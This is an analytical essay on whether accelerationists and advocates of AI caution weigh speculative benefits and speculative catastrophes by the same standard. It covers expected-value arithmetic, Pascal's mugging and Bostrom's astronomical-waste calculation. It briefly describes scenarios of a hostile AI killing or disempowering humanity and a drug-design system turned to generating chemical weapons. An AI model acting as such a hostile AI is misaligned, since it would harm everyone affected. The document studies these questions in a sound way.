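# Speculative AI benefits and speculative AI catastrophes: are they weighed by the same standard?

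## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Advanced artificial intelligence might cure most diseases and end poverty, and it might kill everyone. Both are forecasts about machines that do not exist yet, and anyone deciding how fast AI should develop must weigh one against the other. Critics of AI caution say that its advocates weigh them unfairly, acting on an uncertain extinction while dismissing enormous benefits that are no more uncertain. This possible fault is called asymmetric weighting, which means applying a different standard of evidence, probability cut-off or value weight to possible benefits than to possible catastrophes.

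### A ten-year delay and its two ledgers

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommended that the United States and China together delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the two governments strike a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies work toward superintelligence slowly and in view of one another. Superintelligence would have come in 2030 without the deal, according to the post that announced the scenario, also called *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a later arrival gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

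An opponent of the plan can list the harms people would suffer during its ten-year delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, some 620 million people would die in ten years. The opponent can also count the poverty that faster growth would have ended sooner. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later.

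The 620 million is an upper limit, though, reached only if superintelligence ended all deaths worldwide on the day it arrived. Rodriguez and Cox, in a video about the plan, also say that the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year", which would leave much less poverty to count against the plan than a freeze would.

A delay might also avert a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project expects an unchecked race to end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, either of which would harm the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Estimating how much of that danger a ten-year delay would remove takes a separate guess. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s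 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown. Whoever is right, the comparison should include only the difference that the delay makes. Counting the whole catastrophe as the benefit of waiting is the same mistake as counting all 620 million deaths as the harm.

Legislators already face this kind of choice. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). If the ban held, it would change the entries considerably, because the benefits that depend on superintelligence would never come, whereas under the 2040 plan they would come late.

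### The two camps and the people between them

Accelerationists hold that AI development should go faster, or at least that nobody should slow it for safety's sake. They argue mostly that people now alive would get better medicine and more prosperity sooner. Many also doubt that stopping work on a technology makes it safer, since aeroplanes and anaesthesia became safe through long use, as people found and fixed the faults. Bostrom is not quite an accelerationist, but he has given them one of their sharper arguments in his reply to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. He says one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

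Advocates of caution hold that the risk of AI catastrophe justifies slowing, pausing or placing conditions on AI development, but their proposals differ widely. The campaigner Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a prohibition now, before another warning shot. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would halt progress toward superintelligence until it can proceed safely, potentially for decades. It would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times that many. The drafters admit that their treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", gives up the American lead and opens some paths to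 authoritarian abuse, but they judge a race to be worse. So at least some advocates of caution do consider the benefits, and a critic has to show that they give them too little weight. Both the treaty and the 2040 plan would postpone superintelligence rather than renounce it.

Many people hold views between these. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says in the same paragraph that developers need to slow down. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that a slower pace is the quicker way to arrive, on the motto that slow AI is smooth and smooth AI is fast. For many settings of his model, Bostrom advises moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

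Some people reject the premise that both camps share, which is that superintelligence may be near. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the loudest objection to the 2040 plan was that superintelligence is nowhere near, so there is nothing to slow down. If that were true, there would be neither a takeover to fear nor 620 million people whom a delay might fail to save. The objection has weakened. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation.

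### Expected value, and whose lives go into it

The usual tool for comparing uncertain outcomes is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This example applies it to the ten-year delay, counting only deaths. If the delay lowers the chance of human extinction by 5 percentage points, and 8 billion people are alive, it saves an expected 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million, lives. If superintelligence arriving on time would have had a 50 percent chance of preventing the decade's 620 million deaths, the delay also loses an expected 0.5 × 620 million, or 310 million, lives. The delay then saves more lives than it loses. If the chance of the cures is 80 percent instead, the expected loss rises to 496 million lives, which is more than the delay saves.

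The figures are invented, and the sum is crude (a death at ninety counts the same as a death at nine). But expected value treats catastrophes and cures the same way, because in both cases it multiplies a guess about a technology nobody has seen by what is at stake.

The sum leaves out the future. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might leave billions of people alive and still qualify, which is why the AI Futures Project puts irreversible concentration of power beside extinction. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the world recovered. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think humanity could probably survive AI-driven wars, cyberattacks and economic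 upheaval, and they most fear AI systems able to disempower it permanently.

How much worse the permanent loss is depends on who counts. The person-affecting view considers only how outcomes affect people who exist now or will exist anyway. The impersonal view also counts the good lives of possible future people, whoever they turn out to be. For someone with the person-affecting view, the calculation above is roughly enough. Someone with the impersonal view must also count every generation that extinction would prevent, while the loss from delay grows much less because later generations still get the cures. For this reason, Bostrom could argue from impersonal premises in 2003 that even a very long delay may be justified if it lowers existential risk, although his 2026 paper takes the person-affecting side.

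So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about the pause. The one who gives extinction far more importance may be counting more people, which is a debatable moral position rather than a double standard.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If future people count, their number could be so large that even a minute change in the chance of extinction outweighs anything that happens to the living. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. A stranger asks a passer-by for ten dollars and promises to come back tomorrow and use magic powers to turn it into ten trillion. The passer-by thinks the chance that this is true is one in a hundred billion. At those odds, the promise has an expected value of a hundred dollars, so by expected value the passer-by should pay. Being more doubtful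 doesn't help, because the stranger can always promise a bigger sum. The name also applies to any other case in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff dictates a choice that seems absurd.

Most people respond to the mugger by ignoring probabilities below some cut-off, much as they ignore the chance that a meteorite will hit them on the way to work. This is a sensible habit, but it is awkward as a rule because the answer depends on how the risk is divided up. A one-in-a-million daily risk looks negligible each day, yet over thirty years it adds up to about one percent, and many people buy insurance against smaller risks than that.

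At the odds people usually quote, the worry about AI does not depend on Pascal's mugging. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, which is far above any reasonable cut-off for ignoring small probabilities. The problem returns when the probability is the difference that one small act makes. A donor who lowers the risk by a billionth, and justifies the gift by multiplying that billionth by trillions of future people, is reasoning very much like the passer-by. By contrast, a treaty between the United States and China might shift the risk by whole percentage points. The same problem arises with benefits if someone defends haste by citing a minute chance of some unimaginably good future.

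### What "asymmetric" can mean

People who accuse each other of asymmetry often have different faults in mind, and clearing someone of one of them leaves the others open.

One complaint concerns evidence. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that some of those who warned of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. In December 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, made the reverse complaint that Amodei's essays assert AI's great potential more than they argue for it. Each request for evidence is reasonable on its own. It becomes a double standard when the person making it doesn't ask the same of claims on the other side. For example, an accelerationist might demand a worked-out mechanism for an AI takeover but accept a rough sketch of how AI would cure ageing. Probability cut-offs must also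 apply to both sides, so anyone who dismisses a catastrophe because its chance is one in a thousand has to dismiss an equally unlikely cure.

Two sides that agree on all the evidence may still differ in their value weights. A person may hold that causing or permitting a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In the sum above, with the chance of the cures at 80 percent, the delay lost 496 million lives and saved 400 million. If each life lost in a catastrophe counts one and a half times, the 400 million becomes 600 million and the delay is again the better choice. Scher and colleagues seem to have some such weight in mind when they write that accepting even a 10 percent chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". They point to the nuclear industry, which takes stringent precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times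 less deadly. That comparison is between one risk and another. It doesn't answer the accelerationist's complaint, which is about consistency between risks and benefits, because a society could be too frightened of losses everywhere, including those from nuclear power.

The comparison also depends on the baseline, the state of affairs from which people measure gains and losses. Bostrom insists that the choice is "not between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture", and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette in favour of risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A person can safely decline to play Russian roulette, but people who decline superintelligence go on dying at 170,000 a day. An official who takes today's world as the baseline will not count those deaths against delay, since the delay did not cause them. This can happen even if the official judges the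 evidence fairly and gives losses no special weight. An accelerationist can make a similar mistake by treating superintelligence in 2030 as the normal course of events, and so counting every later cure as a loss to the sick while ignoring the chance that no patients would be left to cure.

All of these fail the same test, which is that a person must apply the same rule to the benefit as to the catastrophe unless he or she names a relevant difference between them. There may be such differences. Extinction is permanent, and a delay might not be. A government that lets AI proceed exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, while one that delays it withholds a gain they never had. Facts like these are the right kind of reason for unequal treatment, but it takes argument to show whether they justify it, and how much. A person can't reasonably discount only one outcome for sounding like science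 fiction, because both do.

People who think they have passed the test may still fail it. Suppose an advocate of caution holds the impersonal view and counts trillions of future people as lost in an AI catastrophe. Bostrom says a well-aligned superintelligence could help avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Some of those wars and weapons might otherwise end humanity, so the advocate also has to count the same trillions as people whom a delay could leave unprotected.

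## The charge that caution about AI uses a double standard

Accelerationists accuse advocates of caution of a double standard in how they treat probabilities, what they assume AI can do, how far ahead they claim to see, and which deaths they leave out of the count. Each of these four charges needs its own premises, so an advocate of caution can be guilty of one without being guilty of the others.

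### Improbable doom and improbable utopia

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, makes the complaint about probabilities in a blog post. In his version of Pascal's mugging, a stranded alien asks for $20 and promises a utopia in return. The sensible reply, Cohen says, is to ask for evidence, because a planet of people who paid every such stranger would soon be ruined. He thinks that people who predict an AI armageddon are in the alien's position. Their predictions are "rank speculation", and someone could just as plausibly speculate that AI will bring utopia and that everyone should hurry. In steps, the argument is:

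1. Nobody has good evidence that advanced AI will cause extinction, or that it will bring utopia.
2. Advocates of caution let extinction guide policy anyway, because the loss would be so enormous.
3. Utopia would be an enormous gain.
4. Outcomes that are equally large and equally unsupported should have equal influence on policy.
5. Therefore advocates of caution should either count utopia as well or stop counting extinction.

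Step 2 is wrong about most of the people it describes. Daniel Speyer, in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular solstice gathering, denies that any major AI safety advocate has said the danger is worth acting on no matter how unlikely it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known pessimist, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone dies, and that he did not mean a remote chance. Cohen himself says the doomsayers think armageddon is inevitable, which makes the alien an odd comparison. Yudkowsky may be badly overconfident, but someone who thinks doom is likely and utopia unlikely is consistent in planning for doom.

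The argument also has a gap between steps 1 and 4. Two outcomes can both lack good evidence without being equally likely, and Cohen gives no reason to think these two are equally likely. He approves of researchers who keep building AI with a strong focus on safety, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should race.

The complaint has more force where the risk is small. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls for slow development until existential risk is negligible, which it suggests means under 0.001 percent per century. Suppose the risk has already fallen to 0.01 percent. Lowering it to 0.001 percent would save an expected 0.00009 × 8 billion, or 720,000, of the people now alive. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about that many people die every four days. If superintelligence could prevent even 2 percent of all deaths, waiting one year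 for that reduction in risk would lose more of those lives than it saved. Defending the target therefore requires counting future people or giving losses extra weight. The paper does count the future, since it warns that extinction could deprive humanity of the cosmos.

Speyer also turns the mugging on the gloomiest pessimists, who would be paying the alien themselves if humanity's odds of survival really were minute.

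### If AI could kill everyone, it could cure ageing

Matthew Barnett, who defends faster AI development mainly for the sake of people now alive, has a better argument, because it starts from what advocates of caution themselves believe. He points out that almost every story in which AI causes extinction features an AI of extraordinary ability. In the TIME essay, for example, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to laboratories, has them make proteins to order, and goes on to build artificial life or molecular machines. Barnett says that people could just as well use technology of that power to cure ageing. His argument has these steps:

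1. AI could kill everyone only if it were extraordinarily capable.
2. An AI that capable could also cure ageing and create great material abundance.
3. Anyone who fears that AI may soon cause extinction must therefore accept that an AI able to cure ageing may soon exist.
4. Slowing AI down would postpone the cures.
5. Therefore anyone who wants to slow AI because of the danger must also count the cures as a serious loss.

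Some advocates of caution agree with this charge. *The costs of caution*, an essay in favour of slowing down, criticises cautious people who ask why anyone would risk the world for "trivial toys". It argues that hopes and fears about AI rest on the same belief that machines may become able to do everything people do and much more. A person can't consistently describe AI as a toy when discussing medicine and as a new intelligent species when discussing extinction.

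So the argument shows that both outcomes are possible if either is, but not that they are equally likely. Let *c* be the chance that AI becomes capable enough for either outcome, and let *g* be the chance that an AI that capable would have aims that are good for people. Leaving mixed outcomes aside, the chance of the cures is *c* × *g*, and the chance of the catastrophe is *c* × (1 − *g*). If *c* is 50 percent and *g* is 90 percent, the cures have a 45 percent chance and the catastrophe 5 percent. If *g* is 10 percent instead, the figures are reversed. Barnett's argument establishes that *c* belongs in both products, but it gives no information about *g*.

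The two sides disagree mostly about *g*. Yudkowsky thinks it is very low, because developers could in principle make an AI that cares about people but do not know how. Other pessimists add that people can live in only a narrow range of conditions, so a powerful AI that remade the world for almost any other purpose would probably kill them. Barnett thinks *g* is high. He says that AI models have become steadily better at doing what their users want, and that he has seen no evidence that this good behaviour hides something worse. He relies on the models' behaviour rather than their ability, from which no one could infer good aims.

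Even the claim that the same ability would serve for both the benefits and the catastrophes is less secure than it looks. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions the possibility that minds only mildly beyond our own could find highly destructive ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. One system could serve both purposes here, as Barnett would expect, but a candidate medicine is still years away from being a cure.

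In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains why even an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner would need time to produce cures. Cells and animals take time to grow, good data are scarce, the body is extremely complicated, and trials on people take years. He also says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get round these obstacles. A hostile AI would have no such scruples, so it might be able to do great harm sooner than an equally capable aligned AI could do comparable good. This weakens Barnett's symmetry but does not remove it, because Amodei still thinks AI could speed up the most important discoveries in biology tenfold or more.

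### Forecasts over billions of years

Barnett also accuses advocates of caution of relying on a kind of forecast that nobody accepts elsewhere. He has in mind Bostrom's impersonal argument of 2003, which puts the future lives at stake at more than 10²³. Barnett objects as follows:

1. Nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty, although they have a great deal of data.
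2. In deciding about housing, surgery or war, people therefore give the very distant future little weight. They would not accept a ruinous war because of a calculation that it would bring benefits over the next billion years.
3. The case for slowing AI gets its overwhelming force from the very distant future.
4. The distant effects of AI policy are no easier to predict than those of other policies.
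5. Therefore people should judge AI policy mainly by its effects in the coming decades.

Vivek Haldar makes the charge more harshly in *AI doomers will doom us*. He cites an estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible future minds from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and says that sacrificing a billion living people looks insignificant next to that number. He thinks this is why some pessimists are so comfortable proposing measures that would cause great suffering now.

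Advocates of caution can answer that extinction is an exception to step 4. Predicting what a housing law will have done by the year 3000 would require tracing its effects through a thousand years of other events. But if humanity dies out in 2035, it is easy to predict that no humans will be alive in 3000. Barnett replies that the AIs that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, so the distant future need not be empty.

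Step 3 is true of Bostrom's argument but not of every case for caution. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that it matters both whether people now alive are killed and what happens afterwards. The TIME essay is almost entirely about people now alive, above all a child who has just lost her first tooth and may not grow up. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the expected loss is 800 million living people, and calculating it requires no forecast about the next billion years. Only someone who thinks the risk is small, or who would accept a very long delay to reduce it, needs to appeal to the distant future.

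Accelerationists would have to follow the same rule. Hendrycks and colleagues were answering people who say that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay, a forecast at least as bold as Bostrom's. Barnett avoids such claims. But his rule gives no more weight to the cures than to the catastrophe, because both might come within a few decades. Nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to predict either, so the comparison with housing is an equally strong objection to both.

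### Counting the deaths that delay would cause

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned the complaint into an accusation of killing. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and that to let people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He named "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign against technology. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that people should prove a new technology safe before they use it, and Andreessen blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power. His argument about AI is brief, but it needs at least these steps:

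1. AI will be able to prevent many deaths, for instance from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.
2. If AI arrives later, some people will die whom it would have saved.
3. Those who block a rescue are as responsible for the deaths as those who kill.
4. Advocates of caution count the deaths that AI might cause but not the deaths that delay would cause.
5. Therefore they use a double standard, and slowing AI is a form of murder.

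Anyone who accepts step 1 can hardly deny step 2. This is the strongest part of the argument, because it corrects a baseline that leaves out today's deaths. *The costs of caution* responds to a similar objection from a man who asked people calling for a moratorium to think of terminally ill people who could not wait.

But when the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) asked about "the lives that AI could just as theoretically end", which Andreessen had not subtracted from the lives it would save. The magazine also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Yudkowsky had come close seven months earlier, when he wrote that he might exempt AI systems trained only on problems in biology from a worldwide ban on large training runs, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. So Andreessen had at least one real opponent, although 404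 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* accuses him of fighting a straw man.

Step 3 would also count it as murder when a drug regulator waits for trial results, knowing that some patients will die in the meantime. People may well call the wait too long, but few would call it murder, since the regulator is trying to save lives and may succeed. And if responsibility for deaths is as strict as Andreessen's argument requires, it must apply to haste too. A developer who ran a 1 percent risk of extinction would be responsible for an expected 80 million deaths. Without step 3, the argument still supports the more modest conclusion that advocates of caution owe the public an estimate of the harm delay would do.

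404 Media also notes that venture capitalists stand to gain if governments leave AI to the market. That's a reason to check Andreessen's claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them. He likewise appeals to financial motives when he says that AI safety experts are paid to be "doomers".

### What advocates of caution say about the benefits

Cautious people's own writings show whether they ignore the benefits. In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky ignores them almost completely. Apart from the possible exemption for biology, he says nothing about diseases that AI might cure, and a reader who knew only that essay could fairly conclude that he had left out half of the comparison.

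Eliezer Yudkowsky has discussed the benefits elsewhere. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, which he wrote with Soares, says that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They accept that delay would cause deaths if superintelligence weren't going to kill "exactly the same people". In the arithmetic above, they count the cures but set *g* close to zero. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that people who expect superintelligence commonly see the outcome as nearly all or nothing, depending on whether developers solve alignment. Someone with that view may value the benefits enormously and still refuse to hurry, because they think hurrying would forfeit those benefits.

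Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to lower their standard of evidence when they suggest alternatives. They recommend gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI, which are reasonable enough. But they also tell dying people to have their brains preserved, because they think an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a person from a well-preserved brain. That is a speculative benefit from a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and they accept it much more readily than the idea that superintelligence might turn out well.

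*The costs of caution* gives the fullest account of the harm delay would do. Besides a daily death toll close to Bostrom's, it counts the five million families a year who bury a child under five. AI might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of top biomedical researchers, compared with tens of thousands today, so a cure for cancer expected in 2200 might come within years of such AI. The writer has grandparents in their nineties and thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living much longer. The essay takes these benefits into account and still favours slowing down, because the writer judges the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe too high.

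Hendrycks and colleagues are more vulnerable to the charge. They describe four kinds of catastrophic risk at length, and in an appendix they ask whether the benefits of AI might justify them. They answer that the benefits could if the risks were negligible. This rule sets a limit on risk instead of weighing risks against benefits. They don't estimate the size of the benefits, and they don't need to, since no benefit would justify a risk above the limit. They defend the limit by saying that extinction is permanent, which is a relevant difference, but an accelerationist is right that the size of the benefits has no effect on the answer.

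Someone who says little about AI's benefits may still give them a lot of weight. Amodei explains that he and Anthropic talked mostly about risks because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist for his own product. He thinks most people underestimate both the benefits and the dangers. A company that talks publicly mostly about risk may therefore still be building AI as fast as it can, as Anthropic's critics on both sides have noticed.

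Some advocates of caution think people could have most of the benefits without the danger. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends closing off uncontrollable general AI while building many other kinds that remain human tools. Barnett doubts that this would work. He says more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He expects cures for ageing or cancer to depend in the same way on general economic progress, which needs general-purpose AI. If he is right, a plan to keep only medical AI would lose more than its supporters admit. Still, they are trying to preserve the benefits, which counts against the claim that they ignore them.

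Haldar adds that cautious people leave out the harm to liberty, since enforcing a ban might mean watching every data centre and chip factory. He was criticising Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's podcast interviews. The same criticism would be unfair to Scher and colleagues, who concede that their treaty creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and to Hendrycks and colleagues, who respond to the worry about surveillance by arguing that governments could track advanced chips much as they track uranium.

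### The same charge in reverse

Advocates of caution can make the reverse charge, that accelerationists count speculative cures but call extinction too speculative to consider. The clearest example is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay published in June 2023 on the website of Andreessen's firm, a16z. He calls the fear of extinction "non-scientific" and asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was near. These are good questions. But in the same essay he promises every child an infinitely compassionate AI tutor, expects AI to reduce death rates in war dramatically, and looks forward to "curing all diseases" and travelling between the stars. He states no testable hypothesis for any of this and doesn't say what would falsify it.

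The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on the essay, pointed out a second inconsistency. Andreessen describes AI as endlessly patient and compassionate when he discusses its benefits, but when he turns to its risks, he describes it as only code, which wants nothing and will no more come alive than a toaster. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Barnett's capability argument also counts against it, because if a machine can cure every disease, comparing it to a toaster is no reason to dismiss what else it could do.

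An accelerationist can reply that new technology has made people healthier and richer for two or three centuries, while frightened critics have repeatedly predicted disasters that never came. On this view, ordinary evidence is enough to expect AI to do good as earlier technologies did, but expecting it to be the exception takes special evidence. That difference is real, so demanding more proof of the catastrophe need not be a double standard.

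However, the record of earlier technologies supports only modest hope. It gives some reason to expect better medicines, but none of those technologies cured all diseases. Andreessen himself predicts in his manifesto an "intelligence takeoff" that will raise human abilities to unimagined heights. If AI is so different from electricity that its benefits will be unprecedented, then electricity's good record is weak evidence about AI's dangers as well. Advocates of caution can also point out that animals have generally done badly when a more intelligent species wanted their land or meat.

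*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophy chapter, makes a version of the opposite charge, against optimism about AI. It considers the argument that people should accept more climate change now to develop a superintelligence that will later solve it, and concludes that there is too little reason to believe that a superintelligence able to solve such problems is close. This is a fair objection to anyone who would accept certain harm now in the hope of being rescued later. But it helps advocates of caution less than they might like, because it lowers *c*, the chance that AI becomes capable enough to cause extinction or find cures, and so makes both outcomes less likely.

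The charge mostly doesn't apply to Barnett himself. He accepts that AI could in principle kill everyone, but thinks it probably won't because of how current models behave. He is also open to some slowdowns, saying that a one-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point would not.

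## The reply that delay costs little and extinction costs everything

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, focuses mainly on people alive today and would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by only one percentage point. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts everyone who might ever live, implies that humanity should accept even a ten-million-year delay for the same reduction in risk. Advocates of caution can use Bostrom's argument to answer the charge of a double standard. They can say that however large the benefits of advanced technology are, a delay would lose only a small fraction of them, while extinction would lose them all.

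### An argument for speed that became one for safety

Bostrom begins much as an accelerationist might. Stars are burning in empty space and nobody is using their energy. A civilisation with very advanced technology could use it to support a huge number of happy lives, so lives that might have been go to waste for as long as no such civilisation exists. He estimates the waste for the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups to which the Milky Way belongs:

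1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. Using technology that engineers already have good reason to think possible, a civilisation could run about 10⁴² computing operations per second with the resources of each star.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.
4. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human lives at a time.
5. If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, which is about 10²⁹ per second.

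Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use his lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He leaves out the rest of the universe because other civilisations are more likely to reach more distant regions first.

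On these figures, hurrying seems more important than almost anything else. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would rather people colonised space one second sooner than have practically any charity succeed. Bostrom thinks many other people should also find the waste from delay appalling, as long as they add up value across persons and don't discount the future steeply.

But so far Bostrom has left out the possibility that nobody will ever colonise anything. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. He concludes that utilitarians should care less about the pace of technology than about "its safety, i.e. the probability that colonization will eventually occur". He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

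### How many years a percentage point is worth

That figure follows from a short calculation. Suppose value accrues evenly over a future of *T* years that ends on a fixed date. Humanity has a chance *p* of surviving to enjoy it if nobody delays, and a higher chance *q* after a delay of *d* years. Leaving aside whatever value the waiting years have, the two choices are equally good when

*q* × (*T* − *d*) = *p* × *T*

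and solving for the delay gives

*d* = (*q* − *p*) × *T* ÷ *q*.

The break-even delay is the gain in survival probability times the duration of the future, divided by the probability of survival with the delay. If the future lasts a billion years and the delay raises the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent, the break-even delay is 0.01 × 1 billion ÷ 1, or 10 million years. If the chance rises from 89 to 90 percent, the break-even delay is about 11 million years, because one percentage point is a larger share of 90 percent than of 100 percent.

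The philosopher Toby Ord derives nearly the same rule in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023), where he plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and measures the area under it. Bringing progress forward shifts the curve to the left, while lowering near-term risk multiplies the whole expected area. If humanity lasted about a million years, as a typical species does, bringing progress forward by a year would be worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

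The break-even delay shrinks in step with the length of the future:

| Length of the future | Longest delay worth accepting to raise survival from 89 to 90 percent |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 11 million years |
| 1 million years | 11,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 111 years |
| 1,000 years | 11 years |
| 100 years | 13 months |

So the reply doesn't depend on humanity spreading across galaxies. A ten-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would break even if humanity had 900 good years ahead of it. The reply does fail for someone who cares only about the next century.

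Discounting has the same effect as a short future. If value counts for 3 percent less each year, an endless future is worth about 33 years at full weight, and the break-even delay for the same percentage point is about four and a half months. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, the break-even delay is 11 years.

The reason for discounting therefore matters. Economists discount money partly because it earns interest and partly because richer people get less out of each extra pound, and Ord points out that neither reason applies to well-being. He also rejects caring less about people merely because they live later, and cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches others. But he accepts that the later a benefit comes, the less likely humanity is to be around to enjoy it.

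This last reason can drastically shorten the break-even delay. Suppose the background risk of extinction, from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, is a constant 0.1 percent a year. Humanity can then expect to last about another thousand years, and the percentage point is worth about 11 years of delay. The answer is the same if a successful superintelligence would end those dangers, because each year of waiting then carries a 0.1 percent chance of never reaching safety. Someone who is pessimistic about nuclear war therefore has less reason to wait for safer AI than someone who thinks the world is otherwise secure.

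### Galaxies that slip out of reach

An accelerationist may object that waiting does permanent damage, because the expansion of the universe is shrinking the part of it that people could ever reach. This is true, and Ord (2021) calculates how fast it happens in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The space between groups of galaxies is growing at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today could only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, and about three pass beyond it each year.

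Three galaxies a year amounts to thousands of stars every second, but it is only about one five-billionth of what is reachable. If this were the only loss from delay, *T* would become 5 billion, and raising survival from 89 to 90 percent would justify a wait of about 56 million years. Adding this loss to the billion-year calculation above shortens the break-even delay from about 11 million years to about 9 million. A ten-year delay would put roughly 30 galaxies out of reach, and raising the chance of survival by about two in a billion would make up for that loss.

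Much longer delays would do serious damage. Ord estimates that waiting a billion years would lose about a fifth of the reachable galaxies, and that after 150 billion years only the 55 in our own group would still be reachable. His figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and could change a lot if that model is wrong. Wasted starlight is less of a worry, he argues, because stars give off less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light. A civilisation that could release energy from any reasonable fraction of ordinary matter would therefore lose little by missing the light that shone before it arrived.

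Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's reasoning to answer the "techno-utopians" who count a galaxy lost with each year of delay, arguing that extinction could lose the whole cosmos. They don't say how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify, but we can estimate it by multiplying the reduction by the length of the future. Lowering the risk from 0.01 percent to their target of 0.001 percent would justify up to 90,000 years of delay if the future lasts a billion years, and up to 90 years if it lasts a million. The target may therefore be quite moderate for someone who counts future generations, even if it looks obsessive to someone who counts only the living.

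### Whether arriving sooner is a gain at all

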